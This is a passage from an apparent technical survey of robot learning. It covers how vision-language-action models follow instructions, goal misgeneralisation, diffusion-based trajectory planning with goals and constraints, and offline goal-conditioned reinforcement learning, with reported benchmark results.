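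Both studies found that instructions affect π0.5's actions, but only Zhang and colleagues tested whether the arm then went to the right object. In their experiments, naming a different object often sent the arm somewhere else, whereas Wulff and Cangelosi found that naming an absent object had little effect. The choice of objects may explain the difference, because Wulff and Cangelosi used objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, so the network had no familiar location to associate with them.

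*Encoded but Not in Control* adds evidence from real robots and simulation. When asked to pick up a different visible object, every policy it tested mostly picked up the scene's original target. Simple classifiers could still identify the requested object from the network's internal values, but that information rarely determined which object the arm picked up.

### Fumbling and doing the wrong task well

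A success rate does not distinguish an arm that drops the right object from one that neatly puts away the wrong one. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, measured the difference with a simulated benchmark in which every scene allows several familiar tasks. They counted how often a robot completed the requested task (S) and how often it completed another one instead (D), and defined the language-following rate as

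L = S / (S + D)

The best VLA they trained was π0.5. With a single arm, its success rates and language-following rates imply roughly these outcomes:

| Test | Requested task | Another task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Objects on the other half of the table | 69% | 13% | 19% |
| New objects of a familiar kind | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 47% | 11% | 43% |
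| New kinds of object | 26% | 33% | 40% |

When the robot failed at a new combination, it usually completed no task at all, but with new kinds of object it often completed the wrong task. The last column is ambiguous because it also includes attempts where the arm grasped the wrong object and then dropped it.

Moving objects did much less harm here than in LIBERO. (The success rate with moved objects is higher than the one for familiar tasks because the test with moved objects used only ten tasks.) The difference from LIBERO may be due to the training data. Each demonstration had its own layout and its own set of other objects, so neither the scene nor the instruction reliably indicated the target's location. However, adding demonstrations of 736 more tasks, with the same amount of training, did not consistently improve generalisation.

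Recognising new kinds of object need not be so hard. On the two-armed version of the benchmark, Wilcox and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model, control the robot through movement commands, without training it on the demonstrations. It succeeded on 41.2% of familiar tasks and 52.4% of tasks with new kinds of object, compared with 68.7% and 18.6% for π0.5.

Completing the wrong task resembles goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define this as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one.

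In their best-known example, an agent in a video game called CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and skilfully avoided obstacles on its way to the right-hand end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had fit the training levels equally well, like the two rules for the agent on a line. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

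The comparison with VLAs is imperfect. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, so a reward defined the intended goal. A VLA trained by behaviour cloning has no reward, and its intended goal comes from an instruction that changes between attempts. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires the agent's behaviour to look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed policy with no goal. An arm that uses its cameras to line up a grasp on the wrong object might meet that condition, but one that repeats a memorised movement might not.

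### Evidence that robots can do new tasks

π0.7 provides the strongest evidence here that VLAs can go beyond their demonstrations. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than the company's earlier models. It also did better on instructions that contradicted the data. In the recordings, robots put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a separate container, and π0.7 could do the reverse when asked.

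π0.7 also transferred skills between robots. Its developers had no recordings of a pair of large industrial arms folding laundry, but π0.7 folded shirts with them on 80% of attempts. Expert human operators, controlling those arms for this task for the first time, succeeded on 80.6%. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, instead of at an angle as in the demonstrations on smaller ones.

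Part of the explanation is that training included more information about each recording. Besides an instruction, the prompt could contain the current step, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes and an image of the desired result. This let the developers use poor demonstrations without teaching the robot to copy them by default. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 and a speed faster than most recordings of the task, but within the recorded range. The data therefore cover the requested outcome, unlike a request for an impossible return.

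Task variety also mattered. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data lowered success on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

Success rates were about 60% to 80% on new tasks, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked, but it could load one into the fryer when a person gave it an instruction for each step. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a task is new when the dataset is so large. For example, they had no robot recordings of the air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' datasets.

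### When a generated goal image misleads the robot

In some tests, a second network turned the instruction into images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and π0.7 received these images along with the instruction. The robot needed the images to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because all the recordings showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The image generator had learned from web data as well as robot recordings, so it could depict an outcome that no robot had demonstrated.

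But the generated image can itself be wrong or unfamiliar. In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues identify two ways it can mislead the policy that chooses the actions. First, the image may show a plausible next moment that does not advance the task. In one example, a robot was putting a pepper in a bowl when the generator produced an image that did not lead towards the bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped the pepper. Following such an image can also take the robot into a situation where the next image is even less useful.

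A goal image may show the right outcome but look slightly wrong, with altered colours, blurring or distorted objects. A policy trained only on real camera images was not trained on such goals, so it may choose a poor action even when the outcome is familiar.

Hatch and colleagues address the first problem with a classifier that estimates whether moving from the current image to a proposed goal image would make progress on the instruction. They train it on real examples and on false ones that have the wrong instruction, the wrong goal image, or the two images in reverse order. The generator proposes four to eight goal images, and the robot uses the one the classifier scores highest.

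Developers often crop training images and vary their brightness and colour at random, but they usually make the same changes to the current image and the goal image. To address the second problem, Hatch and colleagues make separate random changes to each, so the policy learns to act correctly even when the two look different.

They tested both remedies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row. The figures are the average number it completed before failing:

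| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| With the classifier | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| With separate image changes | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| With both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

SuSIE's policy compares a single generated goal image with a real camera image, so differences in appearance between the two matter a great deal. UniPi generates a whole video and infers the actions from consecutive frames, which share the same visual style, so it benefits more from choosing the right video. On a real arm with new objects and scenes, the two remedies together raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 out of 120. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that uses no goal images, succeeded 74 times.

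Ai and colleagues addressed the difference in appearance more directly by including generated images among the goals used to train π0.7. Neither approach checks whether the robot can reach the goal in the image. The classifier in GHIL-Glue assesses only whether the image would advance the task, so it could accept an image of a block in the far corner of the table even if the policy has never learned to put one there.

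## When goals and constraints are forced on a trajectory generator

A diffusion planner such as Diffuser writes the goal into every plan, so every plan ends there, but a robot may not be able to carry out the steps in between. For example, a plan for putting a block in the far corner of the table might show the block moving normally most of the way and then jumping the last 30 centimetres.

### How local consistency allows new routes

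Inserting the goal into a plan can work well even when no demonstration connects the start to the goal, as with Diffuser's V-shaped paths. Each denoising step uses only nearby timesteps, so each short stretch of the plan has to resemble part of some demonstration, rather than the plan as a whole. In a V-shaped path, only the few timesteps around the corner are unlike the demonstrations.

In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) tested this explanation on a simulated seven-joint arm. Each demonstration moved the arm from one end of a cross to the opposite end, and the test required movements between ends that no demonstration connected. Goal-conditioned policies cloned from demonstrations had always failed a similar test that used the corners of a square.

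The researchers measured the gap between the start and goal that the program wrote in and the states that the network generated next to them. A large gap means that the plan jumps at its ends:

| Network | Start and goal written into the trajectory | Start and goal given as a separate input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (uses nearby columns) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer (uses all columns) | 0.30 | 1.73 |

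O'Mahoney and colleagues argue that a network with access to the overall start and goal during training learns to reproduce whole recordings, so it has none to draw on when given an unfamiliar start and goal. Their measure covers only the ends of the plan, so a small gap does not mean that the arm could follow the middle.

The recordings also have to be easy to join. With the best network, the gap grew from 0.16 to 0.81 when the researchers stopped adding random noise to the arm's commands during data collection, and to 1.62 when they added the same noise to every joint instead. They suggest that recordings that pass through the same place can still be hard to join if the joints always move together in a fixed pattern, which independent noise breaks up.

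### Joining many short trajectories

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, extended this idea to much longer plans. Their planner, CompDiffuser, divides a plan into K overlapping segments, each of which depends only on its neighbours:

p(τ | s, g) ∝ p(τ₁ | s, τ₂) × p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) × … × p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, g)

Here τ₁ to τ_K are the segments, s is the start and g is the goal. Training requires only short recordings. The network learns to remove noise from a segment, given noisy versions of the parts that overlap with the neighbouring segments.

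To make a plan, the program fills all K segments with noise and denoises them together. At each step, it adjusts every segment to fit its neighbours, so the start's influence spreads forwards and the goal's spreads backwards. The program generates several plans this way, keeps the one whose segments match best where they overlap, and blends the overlaps to form a single trajectory.

Luo and colleagues trained on the OGBench "stitch" datasets, with their limit of four maze cells per recording, and tested routes of up to 30 cells. These are the success rates in the largest mazes:

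| Agent | Best value-based method | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 50% | 29% | 68% |
| Ant | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Humanoid | 12% | 5% | 67% |

GSC, an earlier method, also joins segments but averages the two predictions where segments overlap. GCBC scored zero with both the ant and the humanoid. CompDiffuser also solved every task in the ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues designed to require stitching. In the largest maze, the best behavior-cloned policy trained with augmented goals had reached 39%.

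The program achieved these success rates partly by making a new plan whenever the agent strayed too far from the current one. With only one plan per attempt, success fell from 68% to 53% for the ball and from 65% to 27% for the ant.

CompDiffuser also planned only the agent's position on the floor, and a separate network chose the ant's movements. When the plan included the angles and speeds of the ant's joints, success in the largest maze fell to 28%. A plan for the largest ball maze took 5 seconds to generate, compared with 0.23 seconds for a planner that produced the whole trajectory as one piece.

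### Where joined plans break

Luo and colleagues found that CompDiffuser's plans always began at the start and ended at the goal, but sometimes went through walls. In one nine-segment plan for the ant, several segments moved only two or three cells. The segment between them had to cover the remaining distance, which was further than any recording went, and it passed through the walls.

The same thing happens if the user chooses too few segments. One route needed at least eight segments. With three to six, the first segment was attached to the start and the last to the goal, but the middle ones did not meet. Six segments of four cells cover at most 24 cells, so no arrangement of six familiar segments could fill a much longer route. Too many segments did less harm, because the plan went back and forth to use up the extra length.

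*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) identifies a theoretical weakness in planners that stitch segments together using simple rules. An ordinary diffusion model moves a noisy trajectory towards higher probability by following the slope of a single function defined over whole trajectories. The combined updates from separate segments generally do not follow the slope of any such function. The procedure may therefore not sample from any probability distribution over whole plans, so the complete plan may look unlikely even if every segment looks likely. The paper proposes adding up the segments' scores first and then following the slope of the total.

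### Letting the plan miss a poor target

Sometimes the target itself is wrong. *DISCO* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to turn an instruction into a keyframe, a rough position for the robot's hand. A keyframe for picking up a mug might be a few centimetres off, or in a place where the hand never went in training. Ordinary inpainting still forces the actions to pass through the keyframe, which can take the robot into situations that the training data do not cover.

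DISCO replaces this with a compromise at each denoising step. The network proposes a range of possible next versions of the action sequence, with probability density q. The program then solves

minimise ‖a_m − k‖² subject to −log q(a) ≤ γ

where a is the action sequence, a_m is the part of it that should match the keyframe, and k is the keyframe, with noise added to match the current step. The limit γ sets how unlikely the chosen version may be. If the keyframe is within the limit, the result is the same as ordinary inpainting. Otherwise, the program picks the closest point that the limit allows.

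For example, suppose the network proposes a hand position of 10 centimetres and the limit allows a change of 2 centimetres either way. A keyframe at 11 centimetres changes the position to 11, and a keyframe at 30 changes it only to 12. The network then makes a new proposal from that position, so the hand can move closer to the keyframe in later steps if the proposals also shift towards it.

On the CALVIN benchmark, robots completed an average of 3.57 tasks in a row with DISCO, 3.30 with ordinary inpainting and 3.27 with no keyframes. The difference was larger in simulations with new instructions. When a kitchen robot had to do familiar tasks in a new order, the success rate rose from 6% with ordinary inpainting to 31% with DISCO. For new requests about how to grasp four kinds of object, the average success rate rose from 36% to 71%.

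On a real arm, the two methods succeeded about equally often on familiar grasps (35% and 36%). On new grasps, DISCO succeeded 32% of the time and ordinary inpainting never did. The test was small, with ten grasps per object for each kind of request.

Unlike ordinary inpainting, DISCO does not guarantee that the robot reaches the keyframe. That flexibility is useful when the keyframe is only a hint, but not when the user needs the block at exactly that point. Hao and colleagues note that DISCO helps little if the underlying model cannot do the task.

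### Constraints added after training

A user may care about the route as well as the destination, as in the earlier example of the block and the cup of coffee. Unlike a cloned policy that has no input for the constraint, a diffusion planner can account for the cup without retraining, because the program can lower the weight of any trajectory that passes over it.

Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, write the new distribution as

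q(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(−β Φ(τ))

where p(τ) is the original planner's distribution. The penalty Φ(τ) is zero if the trajectory satisfies the constraints, and grows with the size of any violation. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the planner sends the arm along the left side of the table 60% of the time, through the middle 30% of the time and along the right side 10% of the time. Someone puts a cup on the left. If the penalty reduces the weight of the left route to a tenth of its original value, the probabilities become 13%, 65% and 22%. As β increases, they approach 0%, 75% and 25%. The middle route stays three times as likely as the right one.

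Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prove that the penalty never changes the relative odds of the permitted trajectories, and that the probability of a violation approaches zero as β grows. The proof assumes that the original planner gives permitted trajectories some probability.

Sampling from the new distribution is difficult, so methods approximate it or enforce the constraint in other ways:

| Approach | How the constraint enters | What it guarantees |
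|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | The network receives the constraint as an input, and has learned from examples how to use it | Nothing |
| Gradient guidance | Each denoising step includes a push in the direction that reduces the penalty | Nothing |
| Projection | The program replaces each noisy trajectory with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint | The constraint, if the program can compute the nearest such trajectory |
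| Joint sampling | The program works out several finished plans from each noisy one and steers towards those that satisfy the constraint | Nothing, unless a final step corrects the plan |

None of them guarantees that the robot can follow the plan.

Janner and colleagues used guidance in their Diffuser model to combine two requests in a block-stacking task. One weight favoured plans that ended with the blocks in the requested arrangement, and another kept the gripper in contact with the block it was moving. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, Diffuser scored 59 for new arrangements, while two earlier methods scored zero.

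In *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Botteghi, Califano and colleagues (2023) used guidance to push a planner towards safe trajectories. The guidance came from a separate network trained to classify each step of a trajectory as safe or unsafe. If the robot is moved to a new room, only this classifier needs retraining. But as *DiRecT* (2026) points out, this kind of guidance pushes a plan towards satisfying a constraint without guaranteeing that it will.

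Projection ensures that a trajectory satisfies the constraint, but *Integration Matters* (2026) notes that repeatedly projecting noisy trajectories can distort the denoising process. Projection also requires a mathematical description of the constraint in advance, which may not exist if the robot learns what is forbidden only by observing violations.

### Projection and joint sampling compared

Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, ran a simple test of projection in which the training data form a ring and a constraint added later permits only a small region. Every projected sample satisfied the constraint, but 31 of 64 were far from the ring. With their own method, JM2D, 60 of 64 samples satisfied the constraint and stayed within the data.

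The difference comes from when each method applies the constraint. Early in denoising, a sample is mostly noise, so the nearest point that satisfies the constraint may be far from the training data. Projection moves the sample to that point, and later steps may not move it back towards the data. JM2D first denoises the current sample to completion several times, which gives a set of possible finished samples. It then gives more weight to those that satisfy the constraint and adjusts the noisy sample towards them. Because the finished samples come from the trained network, they tend to stay close to the data.

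Jung and colleagues also compared the methods on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a line while avoiding obstacles. The training data included some of the obstacles, and the researchers added others for the test. Attempts counted as successes only if the arm reached the line safely:

| Method | Obstacles added top left | Top right | Both | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPCC (projection of the whole trajectory) | 87% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
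| SafeDiffuser (projection of each state) | 15% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| MPD (gradient guidance) | 13% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| JM2D | 77% | 83% | 84% | 75% |

DPCC did best in the first case. It uses an approximate model of how the arm moves and leaves extra space around obstacles to allow for errors in that model. In the cluttered case, which Jung and colleagues designed themselves, the extra space blocked the narrow gaps the arm needed to pass through.

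Most of JM2D's advantage over guidance seems to come from applying the constraint to finished plans. When the researchers applied it to noisy trajectories, success fell to 0–13%, about the same as MPD. Applying it to a rough one-step estimate of the finished plan raised success to 32–47%, and using ten denoising steps raised it to 70–84%. The extra denoising makes the method slow.

JM2D can also generate a plan together with a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, which is where the name "joint sampling" comes from. The researchers tested this in a maze whose walls were thicker than in training. A safety filter took over whenever the plan was unsafe, so no attempt hit a wall. The filter intervened in 52% of time steps when the program made the plan first and looked for a backup afterwards, compared with 24% for JM2D. Success rates were similar, at 90% for the two-step method and 94%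 for JM2D. With a weaker backup system that could accelerate in only some directions, the two-step method succeeded in 60% of attempts and JM2D in 88% in one version, and in 62% and 76% in another.

JM2D itself does not guarantee safety, so Jung and colleagues correct any plan that still violates a constraint. They also say the method works only if the trained planner sometimes produces plans that satisfy the constraint.

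### An arm with damaged joints

Some constraints are simple enough to enforce exactly. *Moving On, Even When You're Broken* (Briscoe-Martinez, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studies a seven-joint arm whose joints can lock, slow down or lose part of their range. Its planner, DEFT, receives the minimum and maximum angle and speed of each joint, and learns from examples how to move within such limits.

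Because learning does not guarantee that a plan stays within the limits, DEFT also clamps the trajectory. If a joint can turn at most 40 degrees and the plan puts it at 50, the program changes the value to 40. Clamping is a form of projection that is easy to compute because each number has its own limits. At each denoising step, the program writes in the start and goal, clamps the trajectory, runs the network, clamps the result, and writes in the start and goal again.

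The program writes in the goal after clamping, so if the goal is outside the limits, the plan would still end with the joint at an angle it cannot reach. Clamping also limits each number separately, so it does not ensure that the angles and speeds in a plan are consistent with each other.

DEFT learns another kind of constraint only through conditioning, and the program does not enforce it. For tasks such as pushing or wiping, the hand has to move in a straight line at a fixed height without tilting, and clamping a single joint can move it off that line. In simulation, DEFT succeeded on 99.6% of ordinary movements and 46.4% of straight-line ones. Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues compared it with conventional planners, which scored 42.4% and 30.9% respectively.

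The low score for straight lines is partly due to impossible tasks. The researchers checked that the start and goal were suitable, but not that the damaged arm could move between them in a straight line. The score therefore does not measure how often DEFT failed to find a plan when one existed.

Damage unlike that in the training data reduced overall success only slightly, from 78.3% to 73.6%. Clamping may largely explain why the drop was small, because it works the same way for any limits. In simulation, a version without conditioning satisfied the constraints almost as often, within one or two percentage points.

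On a real arm, the full system completed a drawer task in all ten attempts, and the version without conditioning completed it in six. But the researchers also attribute some failures to missing start and goal inpainting, so the difference does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

### When no plan satisfies the request and resembles the data

All these methods have to balance meeting the goal or constraint against staying close to the training data. In DISCO, a higher γ lets the actions move closer to the keyframe but further from what the network would normally produce. Stronger guidance makes a constraint violation less likely but can produce a trajectory the robot cannot follow. O'Mahoney and colleagues saw this when they guided an arm around an obstacle after training on almost straight movements. As they strengthened the guidance, the plans became less physically consistent, especially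 at the ends.

A better planner can reduce the conflict. O'Mahoney and colleagues added noise to the finished plan, split it in half, and denoised each half separately with the midpoint fixed. They also included half-length trajectories in training. Together with their other changes, this let the arm avoid spheres up to four times as large as an earlier planner could. But the plans were still limited to movements the network could produce.

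Sometimes no trajectory with positive probability satisfies the constraint. Suppose every route that the planner can generate to the tray passes over one of two places, and the user puts a cup in each. Projection may then produce a route that avoids the cups but that the arm cannot follow. A finite penalty still gives a valid distribution and favours smaller violations, but every route in it passes over a cup.

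Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore check each plan before the robot uses it. If every plan fails, the program searches further for a limited time, then falls back on the next action from the previous plan. That action is reasonable only if the previous plan passed the check, the constraints have not changed since, and the robot has followed the plan accurately. For example, if someone has just put down a cup, the old plan may take the robot over it.

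Every sampled plan may fail for any of several reasons, and the failures alone are not enough to tell which. Permitted plans may be so rare that the program missed them, in which case more sampling would help. There may be a safe route around the edge of the table that no demonstrator used, and new demonstrations could teach it. Or the robot may be unable to do what the user asked, as with some of the straight-line requests to the damaged arm.

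## Whether learned values or planning prevent the failure

A robot could choose actions using learned values instead of mapping a state and a goal directly to an action. It could also learn to predict the results of its actions and search for a plan while it is running. Both approaches can handle some goals on which a cloned policy fails, but they rely on other networks, which can also be wrong where data are scarce.

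### One new request, three methods

The earlier request was to move a block from the left edge of the table to the shelf, but the demonstrations go only from the left edge to the tray and from the right edge to the shelf. Suppose every demonstration carries its block over the middle of the table, ten steps from either end.

A behavior-cloned policy has demonstrations to imitate only once the block is over the middle. Before that, its actions depend on how the network generalizes from other patterns in its training data.

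A value function can learn from the right-edge recordings that the middle is 10 steps from the shelf, and TD learning then yields an estimate of 20 steps from the left edge to the shelf. This works only if the network treats the middle states in the two sets of recordings as alike. The estimates must also rank the actions correctly at each step, and the policy must learn to choose the best one.

A planner can use a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The model's training involves no goals, so it doesn't matter that the left edge and the shelf never appear in the same demonstration. Each step of the new route resembles a recorded step. But the planner has to chain 20 predictions, and if each one adds an error of 2 millimetres in the same direction, the last predicted state is off by 4 centimetres. The planner also has to judge which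 predicted states are closer to the shelf and find a good sequence of actions among a huge number of bad ones.

The far corner of the table is a harder goal because the gripper never reaches it in the recordings, so TD learning has no success to pass back to earlier states. Planning with a dynamics model might work, because moving the gripper by a centimetre has much the same effect everywhere and every recording contains examples of it. Planning would still fail if the corner were out of the arm's reach and no recording showed the arm stopping short.

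### Value-based methods on OGBench

HIQL, a hierarchical version of implicit Q-learning, learns one value function and uses it to train two policies. A high-level policy picks a waypoint, and a low-level policy picks an action to reach it. The values are easier to use this way because two waypoints usually differ much more in their distance from the goal than the results of two single actions do. In the OGBench results from Park and colleagues, HIQL did far better than GCBC in some mazes, but both failed on the hardest tasks:

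| Task | GCBC | HIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, long recordings | 29% | 96% |
| Ant, medium maze, short recordings | 45% | 94% |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0% | 2% |
| One block | 6% | 15% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% |

The long recordings show the ant travelling to distant goals, so they mainly test whether a method can handle a long task. The short "stitch" recordings test new combinations of start and goal. GCBC did better with the short recordings, even though they contain fewer distant start-goal pairs, so missing pairs are unlikely to be the main reason for its 29%. The long recordings supply more distant training goals, which make clones respond less to any goal, as *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* found in other OGBench tasks.

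Some other OGBench datasets contain aimless wandering, which tests learning from poor data, and some mazes have teleporters, which test how a method deals with chance. The block and button tasks test new arrangements of objects. In the 4×4 button puzzle, pressing a button also switches its neighbours, and the 16 buttons have 65,536 possible patterns. All six methods in the original benchmark scored zero on the four-block task, and Sobolev bootstrapping later reached only 3%. This task requires both a new arrangement and a long sequence of movements, so a low score does not show which of the two caused a method to fail.

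Hierarchy does not always help. On a task with one block, ordinary goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 15% for the hierarchical method, HIQL. GCIQL's score rose to 99% with noisy recordings that covered more situations, while GCBC's rose only to 8%. A value function can identify good actions in a poor recording, whereas behavioral cloning copies the bad ones too. Wider coverage also leaves fewer unfamiliar actions whose values the network can overestimate, the error that pessimistic methods try to counter.

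### Values that mistake luck for skill

Suppose a safe route to the goal takes 20 steps. A shortcut takes 5 steps a third of the time and 50 steps otherwise, for an average of 35. HIQL's training penalizes underestimates of a state's value more than overestimates, which favors good results whether they came from better actions or from luck. If underestimates count nine times as much, the shortcut's estimated length settles at about 13 steps, so the agent takes it even though the safe route is shorter on average.

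Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such a route a path mirage. They studied it in OGBench's teleporter mazes, where two entrances send the agent to one of three exits at random and one exit can be a dead end. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next five actions and states, and find the states where its predictions are least certain.
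2. Sort those states into groups, typically 50 to 100, and choose one state from each group as a landmark.
3. Estimate the distance from each landmark to the goal by adding up value estimates for short hops between landmarks.
4. For each possible move to a landmark, check where the recordings went afterwards. Raise the cost of the move if they went further from the goal, and rule the move out if they went anywhere with no route to the goal.
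5. Find the cheapest route, and have a HIQL policy follow its landmarks.

In the ant's teleporter maze with short recordings, BGP succeeded on 92% of attempts, HIQL on 36%, and GAS, an earlier graph-based method, on 39%. In the giant ant maze without teleporters, BGP and GAS both scored 88% and HIQL scored 2%, so BGP's gain over HIQL there doesn't depend on its treatment of chance.

Removing parts of BGP showed which ones mattered most. These are average success rates with two sets of teleporter recordings:

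| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91% |
| Landmarks chosen at random | 69% |
| Distances from single long-range value estimates | 47% |
| Moves judged without checking what happened next | 44% |

BGP adds several settings, and Bae and colleagues report results for the best combination they tried. Building the graph and planning with it also take extra computation. BGP can avoid a dead end only if the recordings show it. If a teleporter has three equally likely exits, there is a 13% chance that five recorded trips through it all miss a particular exit. BGP is also very cautious by design, since one recorded route to a dead end is enough to rule out a move. If every route carried a small risk, BGP might have no route left.

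### Sharing experience between similar situations

Values can also fail because the recordings show only poor actions in some places. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) address this in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by describing each short movement relative to the agent. For example, an agent that learns "go to the corner ahead" instead of "go to corner A" can apply what it learned at one corner to all the others.

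They explain the benefit with an error bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. The bound grows with the square root of

κ = max d*(s, a, g) / d_data(s, a, g)

where d* is how often the best policy encounters a combination of state, action and goal, and d_data is how often the policy behind the data does. If the best policy needs a combination that never appears in the data, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Grouping similar situations adds up their frequencies before the division. Suppose the best policy lifts a block at the left edge on 1% of its steps, but the data contain no lifts there. The ratio is infinite. If lifts anywhere make up 4% of the best policy's steps and 5% of the data, the ratio for the whole group is only 0.8. This is helpful only if lifting works the same way everywhere in the group.

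The researchers changed HIQL in two ways. The first version, ARLi, trains the network that encodes waypoints together with the low-level policy instead of the value function, much as Hyeon and colleagues did, so that waypoints that require similar actions get similar codes. ARLi also uses separate value functions for choosing waypoints and choosing actions. The second version, ARLe, gives the low-level value function only the difference between the waypoint and the current state. The table compares both with the best of four other methods, three of them versions of HIQL:

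| Task | Best other method | ARLi | ARLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 button puzzle | 49% | 78% | 88% |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 100% | 86% | 44% |
| Two blocks | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ball, giant maze, long recordings | 55% | 48% | 16% |
| Ball, giant maze, short recordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 49% in the first row is uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way, because each method had only four training runs and the results varied widely. Walls are a likely cause of ARLe's low score in the ball maze. ARLe has to give the same value to any two trips with the same difference in position, even if a wall makes one much longer.

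Neither version helped with the ball's short recordings, on which Bae and colleagues report 99% for BGP. Sharing short movements does not solve the problem of choosing the right sequence of waypoints.

### Trial and error in simulated buildings

An agent can also collect its own data instead of learning from someone else's recordings. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared behaviour cloning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs the current policy and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Both agents had to navigate simulated buildings using a first-person camera image and the goal's position relative to them. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

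Training used four buildings, with 2,000 start-goal pairs in each. The clone learned from the shortest route for each pair, while PPO trained on the same pairs by trial and error. The tests used 200 pairs from training and 200 new ones in each of these buildings, plus 994 pairs from 14 new buildings. Song measured the success rate and a stricter score, SPL, which penalizes detours. A successful route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

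On familiar pairs, the clone scored about 96% on both measures and beat PPO by 13 percentage points on SPL. On new pairs, PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time and beat the clone on both measures, and it also did better in the new buildings. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's SPL on new pairs and in new buildings almost to PPO's level, but its success rate stayed well below PPO's.

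Song suggests that PPO stitches together parts of earlier attempts, including failed ones, through TD learning, but the experiment does not establish this. In the PPO formulas given, an action's score comes from the rewards the agent collected afterwards, minus a value estimate, so the score itself does not combine rewards from different trajectories.

Compounding error could explain much of the difference. The clone's SPL and success rate were equal, so it took the shortest route every time it reached the goal. It apparently never recovered from a mistake. The demonstrations contained no mistakes, so they couldn't teach it how to recover, while PPO made many mistakes during training and could learn from them.

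Unlike the clone, PPO also had help from a reward that partly measured how much closer each step brought it to the goal along the shortest walkable route. Computing this part of the reward requires a complete map of the building during training, and PPO failed completely without it. To train this way, a real robot would need such a map or another source of frequent rewards, as well as time to practise safely.

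### Planning with a learned model

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, made a controlled comparison between planning and several policies learned from fixed data. Their planner, PLDM, has an encoder for images and a dynamics model that predicts how the encoding changes after each action. For a sequence of actions, it adds up how far each predicted state is from the goal:

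cost = Σ ‖h(g) − ẑₜ‖

Here h(g) is the encoded goal image and ẑₜ is the predicted encoding after t steps. The program tries many action sequences, favours those with low costs, carries out the first action and plans again.

In one test, a dot had to move between two rooms joined by a door. Each dataset contained 3 million steps. In the first, about 35% of the recordings went through the door, and in the second, none did:

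| Method | Some recordings use the door | None do |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

With good data, planning with PLDM did worse than cloning. The researchers suggest that PLDM gains less from good routes because it learns only how actions change the scene. When the data had no door crossings, PLDM did better than the clone but still failed about two thirds of the time. This dataset may require more than stitching, because if no recorded step crosses the doorway, a method cannot connect the rooms by joining recordings and has to generalize to the missing steps.

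HILP, the only method that always succeeded, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. It then trains a policy to move in any requested direction within that representation, so the direction toward an unfamiliar goal can still be one the policy has already trained on.

The results were different when the walls changed. Each method was trained on random movements in 5 to 40 mazes and tested in new ones, with an image of the whole maze as input. PLDM succeeded even after training on only five mazes, while all the other methods, including HILP, did poorly. Every method scored 100% when trained and tested in a single maze, so basic control was not the problem. When a wall moves, the best action for a given position and goal can change completely, but a dynamics model only has to learn that walls stop the agent, which is true in every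 maze.

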